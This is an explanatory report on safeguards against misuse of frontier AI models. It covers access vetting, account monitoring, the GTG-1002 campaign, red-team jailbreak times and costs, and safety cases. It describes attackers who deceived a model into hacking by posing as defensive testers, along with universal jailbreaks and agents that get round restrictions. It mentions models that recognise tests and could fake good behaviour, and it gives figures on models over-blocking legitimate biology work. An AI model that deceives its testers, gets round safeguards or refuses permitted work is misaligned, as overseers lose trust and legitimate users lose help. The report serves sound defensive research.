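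The 99 rejected defenders are unlikely to be a random selection. A large company has a public record and staff who can fill in the forms, whereas a freelance security tester doing the same work may have neither. Limiting Mythos 5.1 to US organisations also excluded defenders elsewhere, however good their credentials. Vetting takes time too, which is a serious problem for defenders like the OpenCode team, who needed special access during an attack.

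Access limits have considerably restricted biologists' use of AI models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered research groups credits and subsidised plans, but limited people working in biology and chemistry to the company's less powerful Opus models because Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug-development questions. A programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos had only just enrolled its first participants.

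Access has since become somewhat easier. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and invited organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for access to Mythos through expanded verification programmes, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Fable still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

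A developer can also offer a restricted model through a product with a narrow purpose. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity programme if they use it through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. They can then use the model for defence without getting all its other abilities. Scientists might get access through a public institution. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind hopes to provide trusted access to its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

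### When restricted access stops protecting

Restricting a tool helps only while outsiders can't get or build something equivalent. In hacking, open models already catch up with closed ones within months. Biological tools are often small, and some developers keep the code private but publish a paper that describes how the tool works.

In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from descriptions of them. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that agents could reproduce selected functions of simpler tools but did not clearly reproduce the most complex one. They concluded that withholding a tool's code doesn't by itself control who gets its capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) had warned in July that agents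 might replicate restricted tools or get round the restrictions.

The test covered only three tools, and the agents may have memorized some of the published code during training. They also received suitable training data, which a real outsider might not have. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore recommend more work on controlling data.

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, show why data might be the better thing to protect. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to build. If dangerous abilities need new data on that scale, better coding agents will make less difference than they seem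 to. But some narrow harmful tasks may need little data, and Righetti and colleagues consider the question open.

They still want developers of powerful biological tools to verify their users, and governments to secure sensitive datasets and require companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders. Screening would still work if someone rebuilt a restricted tool, because a person who designs a pathogen on a computer needs physical material to make it.

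### Finding patterns across conversations

Monitoring an account can reveal a harmful project that someone has split into innocent questions. Suppose one user in a million is pursuing such a project, and each question it requires is three times as common among these users as among other users. One question raises the odds to only three in a million. If the questions were independent, ten of them would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which gives a 5.6% chance that the user is pursuing the project. Thirteen would raise the chance to 61%.

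The questions are not independent, because a student taking a course on the subject might ask all 13. The true chance could be far below 61%, so the system should send the account to a human reviewer instead of banning it.

Companies can sometimes find patterns in conversations without having staff read them. Clio, a research system that Anthropic described in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few users, and describes the rest. According to Anthropic, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. The minimum group size protects privacy but also hides rare abuse, such as one person planning an attack.

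Linking conversations over time also requires storing them. The safeguards on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 look for misuse across several requests, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic normally keeps customers' data for 30 days to make this possible. Anthropic is testing an alternative with companies such as Salesforce and Stripe, in which automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own systems. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the models without having their data retained. A small law firm that isn't eligible has to accept the 30-day retention or use another model.

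A thirty-day record may also be too short to catch a patient abuser. Someone who needs to ask 20 questions would finish within that time at one a day, but at one a week they would never have more than five on record, unless the system keeps a note of earlier suspicions.

### Bans, reports and sharing between companies

A reviewer who confirms abuse can restrict or ban the account, and may also need to report it. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to a national clearing house. For many other harms, the company has to decide when a threat is serious enough to report to the police. It risks sending officers to the home of a crime novelist or failing to report someone who then carries out an attack.

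A banned user can also move to a competitor. In July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers reported that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes including weapons engineering, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind monitor accounts, and Google DeepMind has a team that investigates suspicious activity. However, none of them could have seen all of the militants' activity in its own logs.

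Companies could help one another by sharing the identities of people they ban, but an innocent person banned by one company would then be banned by the others too. Sharing descriptions of abusers' methods carries less risk for individuals. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, gives an unusually full account of one investigation. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded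 in a small number of cases.

The attackers told the model it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company, and gave it tasks that looked routine on their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its claims.

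Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also expanded its detection systems and improved its classifiers. The monitoring cut the campaign short, but only after the attackers had got into some of their targets.

Several security specialists were sceptical of the report. It included no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses that other defenders could have used to look for the same intruders. Critics also questioned how much the model had done by itself, since the attackers relied largely on widely available hacking tools, and some dismissed the report as marketing. Anthropic had to correct the attack's stated speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

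Some of these objections are stronger than others. Anthropic had the logs, so it was well placed to know that somebody had used its model for hacking. The figure of 80% to 90% is much less certain because it depends on how one counts work. Anthropic also didn't publish enough evidence for outsiders to check who the attackers were.

### What abuse reports leave out

Developers' abuse reports can only describe abuse that somebody detected. A company that bans 1,000 accounts for abuse may have missed another 100 or another 9,000. If it bans twice as many the next year, abuse may have doubled or detection may have improved.

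Anthropic's late-2026 figures on distillation, in which people train another model on Claude's answers without permission, probably have the same limitation. The company reported that techniques now used in Fable 5.2 cut the data these people collected by 90% to 99%, but it presumably can't count data collected by people it hasn't recognised.

A developer can estimate how much abuse it misses by having testers pose as abusers without warning its monitoring staff. If the staff catch 12 of 40 testers, the detection rate for that kind of abuse is about 30%. Testers can only imitate methods they know, so real abusers with new methods may escape detection more often.

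Another approach estimates how many abusive accounts go undetected, using a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose automated monitoring finds 60 abusive accounts and outsiders report 50, with 30 accounts on both lists. Monitoring therefore found 30 of the 50 accounts that outsiders reported, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all abusive accounts, there are about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 remain undetected. The true number is probably higher, because careful abusers tend to avoid both kinds of detection.

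### Helping careless users

Banning the customer who asked about his smoking charger would not help, and the same is true of most other people who misuse a model without meaning harm. A developer's usage policy can prohibit relying on a model for medical or safety decisions, but few users read it. It has more effect on deployers, who sign contracts and can lose access. Deployers also need documentation of what has been tested. If the shop knows that nobody has tested the model's advice on electrical safety, it can send those questions to staff.

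Models can warn users directly, but they don't always do so. A 2025 study, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that the share of language models' answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The study doesn't show whether the disclaimers changed what users did.

Protecting minors requires knowing which users are minors. Suppose 10% of a service's million users are under 18, and software that guesses age from behaviour catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of adults. The service would restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors. The restricted adults will want a way to prove their age, which brings back the privacy problems of identity checks. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires these services to remind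 users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, at least every three hours. It also requires a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it had at the time. OpenAI worked with mental-health professionals to improve the model's responses, and the share of responses that met its standards on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91%.

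The share of unsatisfactory answers fell from 23% to 9%. However, an automatic grader produced those figures, and when clinicians rated answers in the same project, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also measured only what the model wrote, not what happened to users. To learn whether better answers lead more people to seek help, researchers would have to follow people after the conversation ends, which is hard to do without intruding on them.

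### Bug bounties and disclosure

A bug bounty rewards outsiders who report a flaw privately, as in the contests that tested Anthropic's classifiers. Software companies have used bounties for years, and in September 2025 AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far such methods can help with AI safeguards. Programmers can often fix an ordinary bug completely, but retraining a classifier usually only makes a jailbreak less likely to work.

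In mid-2026, a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that the model had returned with a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still got through, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But they would also trigger the classifier about 99 times, which account monitoring should detect.

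Researchers who find a flaw often give the developer time to fix it before they publish. Before publishing a small experiment on how coding agents can weaken the safeguards of biological models, Righetti and colleagues showed a draft to AI companies, government institutes and biosecurity experts, and offered to delay publication, for example by up to 90 days. The researchers judged the risk of publishing to be low because better tools for the same tasks were already public. A delay is most useful when the developer can repair the flaw. With an open-weight model already in circulation, it mainly gives other defenders time to prepare.

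### Retesting after updates

Developers often adjust safeguards after release, so the results published at launch go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 biology prompts written by specialists. A model should refuse the prompts that are too hazardous for general users and answer the others, which are harmless or borderline.

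| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless or borderline prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October to 5 November 2026 | steady, near 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October to early November 2026 | 88.5% to about 80% | up slightly, at 97–99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, earlier tests | 46% to 74% | steady |

In a single week, Opus 5.5 became much more useful to biologists while still refusing almost every hazardous prompt. Grok 4.7's change was worse, because the share of hazardous prompts it didn't refuse rose from 11.5% to about 20%. SecureBio traces both changes to blocks by the surrounding service. Gemini's earlier change also seems to have come from a new or stricter filter, because almost all its refusals switched from the model's own replies to blocks by the service. Anyone who retested only when a company released a new model would have missed all three changes.

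The electronics shop can do the same on a small scale by keeping a set of test conversations and rerunning them every week and whenever its supplier announces an update. The set should include customers' questions about burning chargers, because a supplier that tightens its filter against arson could start blocking them even if the shop has changed nothing.

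## Testing the safeguards and arguing for release

Refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and bans each stop only some misuse. Before releasing a model that could help somebody cause serious harm, a developer has to judge whether these safeguards together are good enough. That requires testing them as a whole and making an argument that connects the results to the harm people might do.

### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

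AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, divides the work into five steps.

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy that forbids customers to carry out cyberattacks is a rule for customers. The matching requirement for the developer is that its safeguards must prevent customers from using the model for cyberattacks. It should also specify which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them.
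2. The developer lists its safeguards. Some stop people who have access from getting harmful answers, and others keep dangerous people from getting access at all. A third kind, such as a routine for fixing new jailbreaks, keeps the rest working.
3. The developer gathers evidence from red teams, fixed sets of harmful requests and automated attacks. AISI wants outsiders to collect some of this evidence or check it.
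4. The developer schedules further tests, because people keep finding new jailbreaks after release.
5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the schedule together show that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI recommends showing this reasoning to outside reviewers and publishing a version without the sensitive details.

The steps don't cover theft of the model or set a pass mark. AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has reported on, so a developer that took "must prevent" literally could never release anything. In practice, the developer has to find out how much effort a jailbreak takes and decide whether that is enough.

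### How long safeguards hold out against experts

The red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its review of models released up to October 2025, AISI reported that it had found one for every system it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The time needed varied greatly, according to the review and *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the red team, Davies (2025).

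| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological requests | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the experts broke the earlier model with a publicly known attack but had to invent a new one for the later model. That is progress, though Davies calls time a rough measure. Luck also affects how long a search takes. If search times vary like waiting times for random events, a single search of seven hours is compatible with an average of about 2 to 280 hours. The red team also gets better with practice, so a defence that took it seven hours to break in 2025 may be stronger than one that took it seven hours a year earlier.

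The second comparison shows that the progress was narrow. Developers had added classifiers and special training to prevent misuse for biological weapons, but the same model's safeguards failed in minutes on other subjects. Someone who reads about the five hours and someone who sees a jailbreak screenshot on social media can therefore both have good evidence for opposite conclusions about the same model.

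More capable models were only slightly harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, the difficult science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found a correlation of about 0.3 (R² = 0.097). Differences in capability therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance, far too little to explain a fortyfold increase in attack time. The institute attributes the improvement mainly to how much developers spend on defences.

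The most recent available figure for how long experts took to jailbreak a model is for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had identified, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours. In 2025, a jailbreak for non-biological requests took ten minutes on one model. The longer time for GPT-5.5 suggests that strong protection has spread to hacking, though the models and requests differ. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

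Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can run such software, computing costs will matter more than expert time.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, already measures safeguards by how much they cost to break. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for hacking alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000.

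That result is compatible with AISI's, because FAR.AI's software combined known methods, whereas AISI's experts invent new ones. A jailbreak of Fable 5 had also prompted US export controls only weeks earlier. The full study, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), tested 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts. If 1,000 independent attacks all fail, up to 0.3% of attacks of that kind could still succeed. The $14,000 figure is also a statistical lower bound, so it depends partly on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold, so a skilled attacker could probably spend less than the published figures.

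### From red-team time to risk

Figures like seven hours or $14,000 are not enough to tell whether a model is safe to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to convert the time an attack takes into expected harm. The paper models the attacker as a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by a particular route.

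Experts on that route first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need to make. Red-team members then try to get answers from the guarded model, taking the requests in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Plotting the number of requests each member has had fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards gives an evasion-time curve. A steep curve means the safeguards delay an attacker only briefly.

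A red team that kept losing its accounts to bans would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore lets the testers continue, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score for each ban. A second team measures how much to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. If a new account takes ten days and a tester would have lost three accounts, the developer adds 30 days. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the second team can't try, such as using stolen documents.

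The developer combines the curves and extends them to cover longer attempts. The result is *E*(*r*), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests. It varies from person to person, so Clymer and colleagues treat it as a random quantity.

The next step is to work out how much that delay reduces harm. The calculation uses three curves for the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*: *n*(*t*) with no model, *u*(*t*) with the unguarded model and *g*(*t*) with the guarded one. Experts estimate the first two. They also estimate the number of attempts a year (*a*), the average damage from a success (*D*), and *f*(*t*), which describes how long people are willing to keep trying. Then

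risk without the model = *aD* ∫ *n*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

risk with the guarded model = *aD* ∫ *g*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

uplift = risk with the guarded model − risk without the model

Each integral is an average chance of success, weighted by how many people try for each length of time. The published paper has the unguarded curve in the first formula. This is evidently a misprint, because with that curve a guarded model could never appear to add risk.

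The experts don't have to guess *g*(*t*), because it follows from the red team's results. If a person with the unguarded model makes *Q* requests per unit of time, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q*. With safeguards, the same requests take longer but help just as much once fulfilled, so

*g*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*)

The safeguards therefore stretch the unguarded curve out over a longer time.

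### A worked case

Suppose every attempt lasts six months, and 1% succeed without a model. Someone using an unguarded model gets one useful answer a day, and their chance of success grows by one percentage point a month. Safeguards add two days to each answer, so each takes three days instead of one. In six months, the person gets as many answers as an unguarded model would give in two months.

| Situation after six months | Chance of success | Uplift |
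|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | none |
| Unguarded model | 6% | 5 points |
| Guarded model | 2% | 1 point |
| Guarded model with a free universal jailbreak from the start | 6% | 5 points |

If 20 people a year make an attempt and each success does $100 million of damage, each percentage point added to the success rate increases expected damage by $20 million a year. The uplift is then $100 million a year without safeguards and $20 million with them. A developer that had set a limit of $50 million a year could release the model only with safeguards.

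The safeguards work here by making people run out of time. Someone willing to continue for 18 months would reach the same 6% as someone who had the unguarded model for six months. The estimate of how long people persist therefore matters as much as the red team's result.

The example adds two days to every answer, but somebody who finds a universal jailbreak is delayed only once, because the same jailbreak works for every request. If novices could find one in seven hours, as AISI's experts did, they would lose about one day out of six months, and their chance of success would still be just under 6%. By this calculation, the improvement from ten minutes to seven hours would hardly reduce the risk, but the institute expects novices to take far longer than its experts. A four-month search would bring the chance down to 2%, the same as tripling the time does. The developer can also make a jailbreak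 less useful by finding and fixing it before anyone has used it much.

Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release. They propose that the red team keep searching for jailbreaks, with the same access to social media and black markets as an attacker. The developer should pay people who report jailbreaks, and buy jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer would have a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

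Fixing a jailbreak within a month may be soon enough because a jailbreak doesn't help everybody at once. Suppose a free one appears when somebody is three months into an attempt. That person's chance of success is then 1% and rises by one percentage point a month, reaching 4% at six months. If the developer fixes the problem after one month, the chance at six months is only about 2.7%. Clymer and colleagues simulated many attempts that started at different times. With their example figures, risk passed the limit three months after the safeguards failed completely.

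### The safety case, claim by claim

A safety case puts these pieces into one structured argument, with evidence for each claim. The conclusion of this one is that the model with its safeguards adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The model can push risk over the limit only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
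| The test requests represent what those novices would ask | Experts' judgement |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the released product | A comparison of the two versions |
| Red-team members are abler than the average novice, with at least equal resources and good reason to try hard | Hiring, pay and access |
| The model behaves in the test as it will after release | Arguments that it has little reason, and too little skill, to pretend |
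| The time added for bans is not too long | The second red team and experts' judgement |
| The calculation doesn't understate risk, even if the safeguards suddenly fail | Experts' judgement and simulations |
| The developer will correct a dangerous release within a month | Written policies |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written policies, and the lack of outsiders able to remove them |

If all the claims hold and the estimated risk for the coming month is below the limit, the developer always has time to act before the risk exceeds the limit. The format lets a critic challenge one claim and see whether the conclusion still holds. It also shows how many claims depend on experts' judgement or the developer's own promises.

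In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that language models seemed unable to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Models have since become better at recognising tests, so a developer would need new evidence to support this claim. Their other argument has held up better, since even a model with bad goals of its own would have little reason to help amateurs build weapons.

### Where the argument could fail

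The test requests may not be representative. Suppose the safeguards cover one subject poorly, and half the answers in the worked case concern that subject and take one day each to get instead of three. The average falls from three days to two, and the chance of success after six months rises to 3%. The uplift is then two points, double the estimate from testing only the well-protected subject. This is a realistic worry because, even within one category of misuse, AISI found models that answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are especially easy or close to legitimate ones, so that an attacker who fails at those would probably fail at the rest. That works only if the experts correctly judge which requests are easiest.

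A red team can also be more skilled than the average novice and still miss jailbreaks that the public finds. Suppose a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours of searching on average. A red team that searches for 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of finding nothing. If 100,000 hobbyists each spend an hour a month, they will find about 100 jailbreaks a month, and posting one online is enough to make it available to every novice. Clymer and colleagues recognise this problem, so they rely more on continued testing and quick repairs than on the red team's result before release.

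They also say that red team members should own no shares in the developer, because a successful attack could delay a profitable release, and that members should earn a bonus for raising the estimated risk. Bonuses can't make up for a lack of skill, though, and a developer that hires and pays its own testers still has an interest in choosing weak ones. Outside testing, as in AISI's third step, is a better protection against that.

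Many of the numbers are very uncertain. The laboratory trial with 153 novices couldn't establish whether models helped them at all, so nobody can estimate the unguarded curve confidently. The number of attempts and the damage from each are even harder to estimate because large-scale attacks are rare. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. Developers can choose pessimistic values, but people would soon disregard a calculation that always predicted disaster.

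In the worked case, safeguards remove four fifths of the uplift regardless of the number of attempts or the amount of damage, because both cancel out of the ratio. A developer can therefore more easily defend a claim about how much its safeguards help than a claim about the total harm that remains.

The cancellation fails if the model changes how many people try. Suppose the model's release raises the number of people who make an attempt from 20 a year to 40. With the guarded model, 2% of the 40 succeed, or 0.8 a year, compared with 0.2 a year if the model didn't exist. The uplift is 0.6 successes a year, three times the original estimate. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts. They admit that some of their assumptions are false but believe that developers can make all of them cautious, in this case by assuming a high number of attempts with the model.

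The formula can also produce a negative uplift. If safeguards made every answer take 12 times as long, the guarded chance would be 0.5%, below the 1% for people with no model. In reality, a person making little progress would stop using the model and do at least as well without it. When safeguards stop some people and barely slow others, these misleading negative values can offset real increases in the average, so a careful developer would count each of them as zero.

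Harms that need few requests are the hardest to fit into the argument. Two extra days per answer adds four months to an attack that takes 60 answers, but only six days to one that takes three. The harm may then be over before the developer notices the jailbreak, in which case a month to respond is useless. Clymer and colleagues limit their case to attempts that last for weeks and leave faster harms as an open problem. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak is worrying because some cyberattacks need much less time than making a weapon.

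A developer may not need an argument about safeguards. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions the alternative of showing that a model is not capable enough to add unacceptable risk, even without safeguards. This argument is simpler when it is true, but harder to sustain as models improve. Developers can also argue that society has become better at withstanding the harm, for example because operators of critical infrastructure have repaired their systems. In the formulas, such measures reduce the damage or the chance of success instead of adding to the attacker's time.

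### How developers decide

Most leading developers use a published safety framework to decide whether to release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine described conditions for halting a release, and eight did so for halting development.

In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the standard from slipping, as it could if each new model were compared with the previous one. Before releasing a model at this level, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly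 dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

A framework of this kind and a safety case both start with the question of whether an unguarded model would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues then compare a numerical estimate with a limit, whereas the word "sufficiently" leaves the company to judge, for example, whether a jailbreak that takes experts six hours is acceptable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests under the framework, red-teaming for hacking and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

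An explicit calculation lets outsiders see which assumptions a company has changed. Relying on judgement instead can reasonably be defended, because the numbers are so uncertain that a precise limit could give false confidence, and a company might adjust its assumptions until it got the answer it wanted. But a company can also adjust a judgement, and outsiders would find that harder to detect.

Anthropic published a longer argument in its *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers all its models, including those it uses only internally. For known chemical and biological weapons, the report relies on classifiers tested through bug bounties, repairs to the jailbreaks the company finds, a search for widely available universal jailbreaks, vetting of exempted users and protection against theft. Its summary rates the remaining risk as "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, it rates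 the risk as low but with substantial uncertainty. It also concludes that continuing to develop and release models passes a cost-benefit test for society, partly because the company's position lets it do other beneficial work. That last argument would not count in a safety case with a fixed limit on risk, and critics may find it the least convincing because Anthropic is judging its own value.

The company assesses how much risk it adds to the risk from other developers, and how much risk there would be if every developer behaved as it does. The second assessment matters because a company that looked only at added risk could justify dropping its safeguards whenever a rival's equally capable model was easy to jailbreak. If every company did so, no well-guarded model would be left, and fixing the rival's model would no longer help. FAR.AI makes the related argument that security depends on the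 weakest capable model an attacker can reach.

### What reviewers find in the frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the same 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a lot by adopting one another's practices.

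Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. None published probability or severity scores for the ways its models could cause harm. A safety case like Clymer and colleagues' needs both a risk limit and such estimates, so on this evidence no company's framework contained enough to build one.

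METR's count of nine companies with conditions for halting a release offers limited reassurance because it covers only whether such conditions exist. Stelling and colleagues also examined how binding they were, and found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final say. A company that says it "may consider" restricting access has not promised to do so, which weakens the safety case's promise to correct a dangerous release within a month.

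The low scores don't prove that the companies manage risk badly. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company with strong internal practices and a short document would score poorly. They also gave credit for having a process without checking whether it was any good, so a company could score well on thresholds set too high to catch anything. Their benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience, and they describe it as an aspiration. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Another review, AI Lab Watch, considered a wider range of evidence, which is largely why it gave Meta 5% rather than SaferAI's 21%.

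The scores are also going out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. Revisions don't always make frameworks stricter. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation, and that xAI had removed specific capability thresholds between its draft and final versions.

Companies sometimes break their promises. xAI released Grok 4 without the test report its framework had led readers to expect. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

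Stronger internal checks would make vague wording matter less, because someone not involved in launching the product could object. Stelling and colleagues found few such checks in the documents. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.
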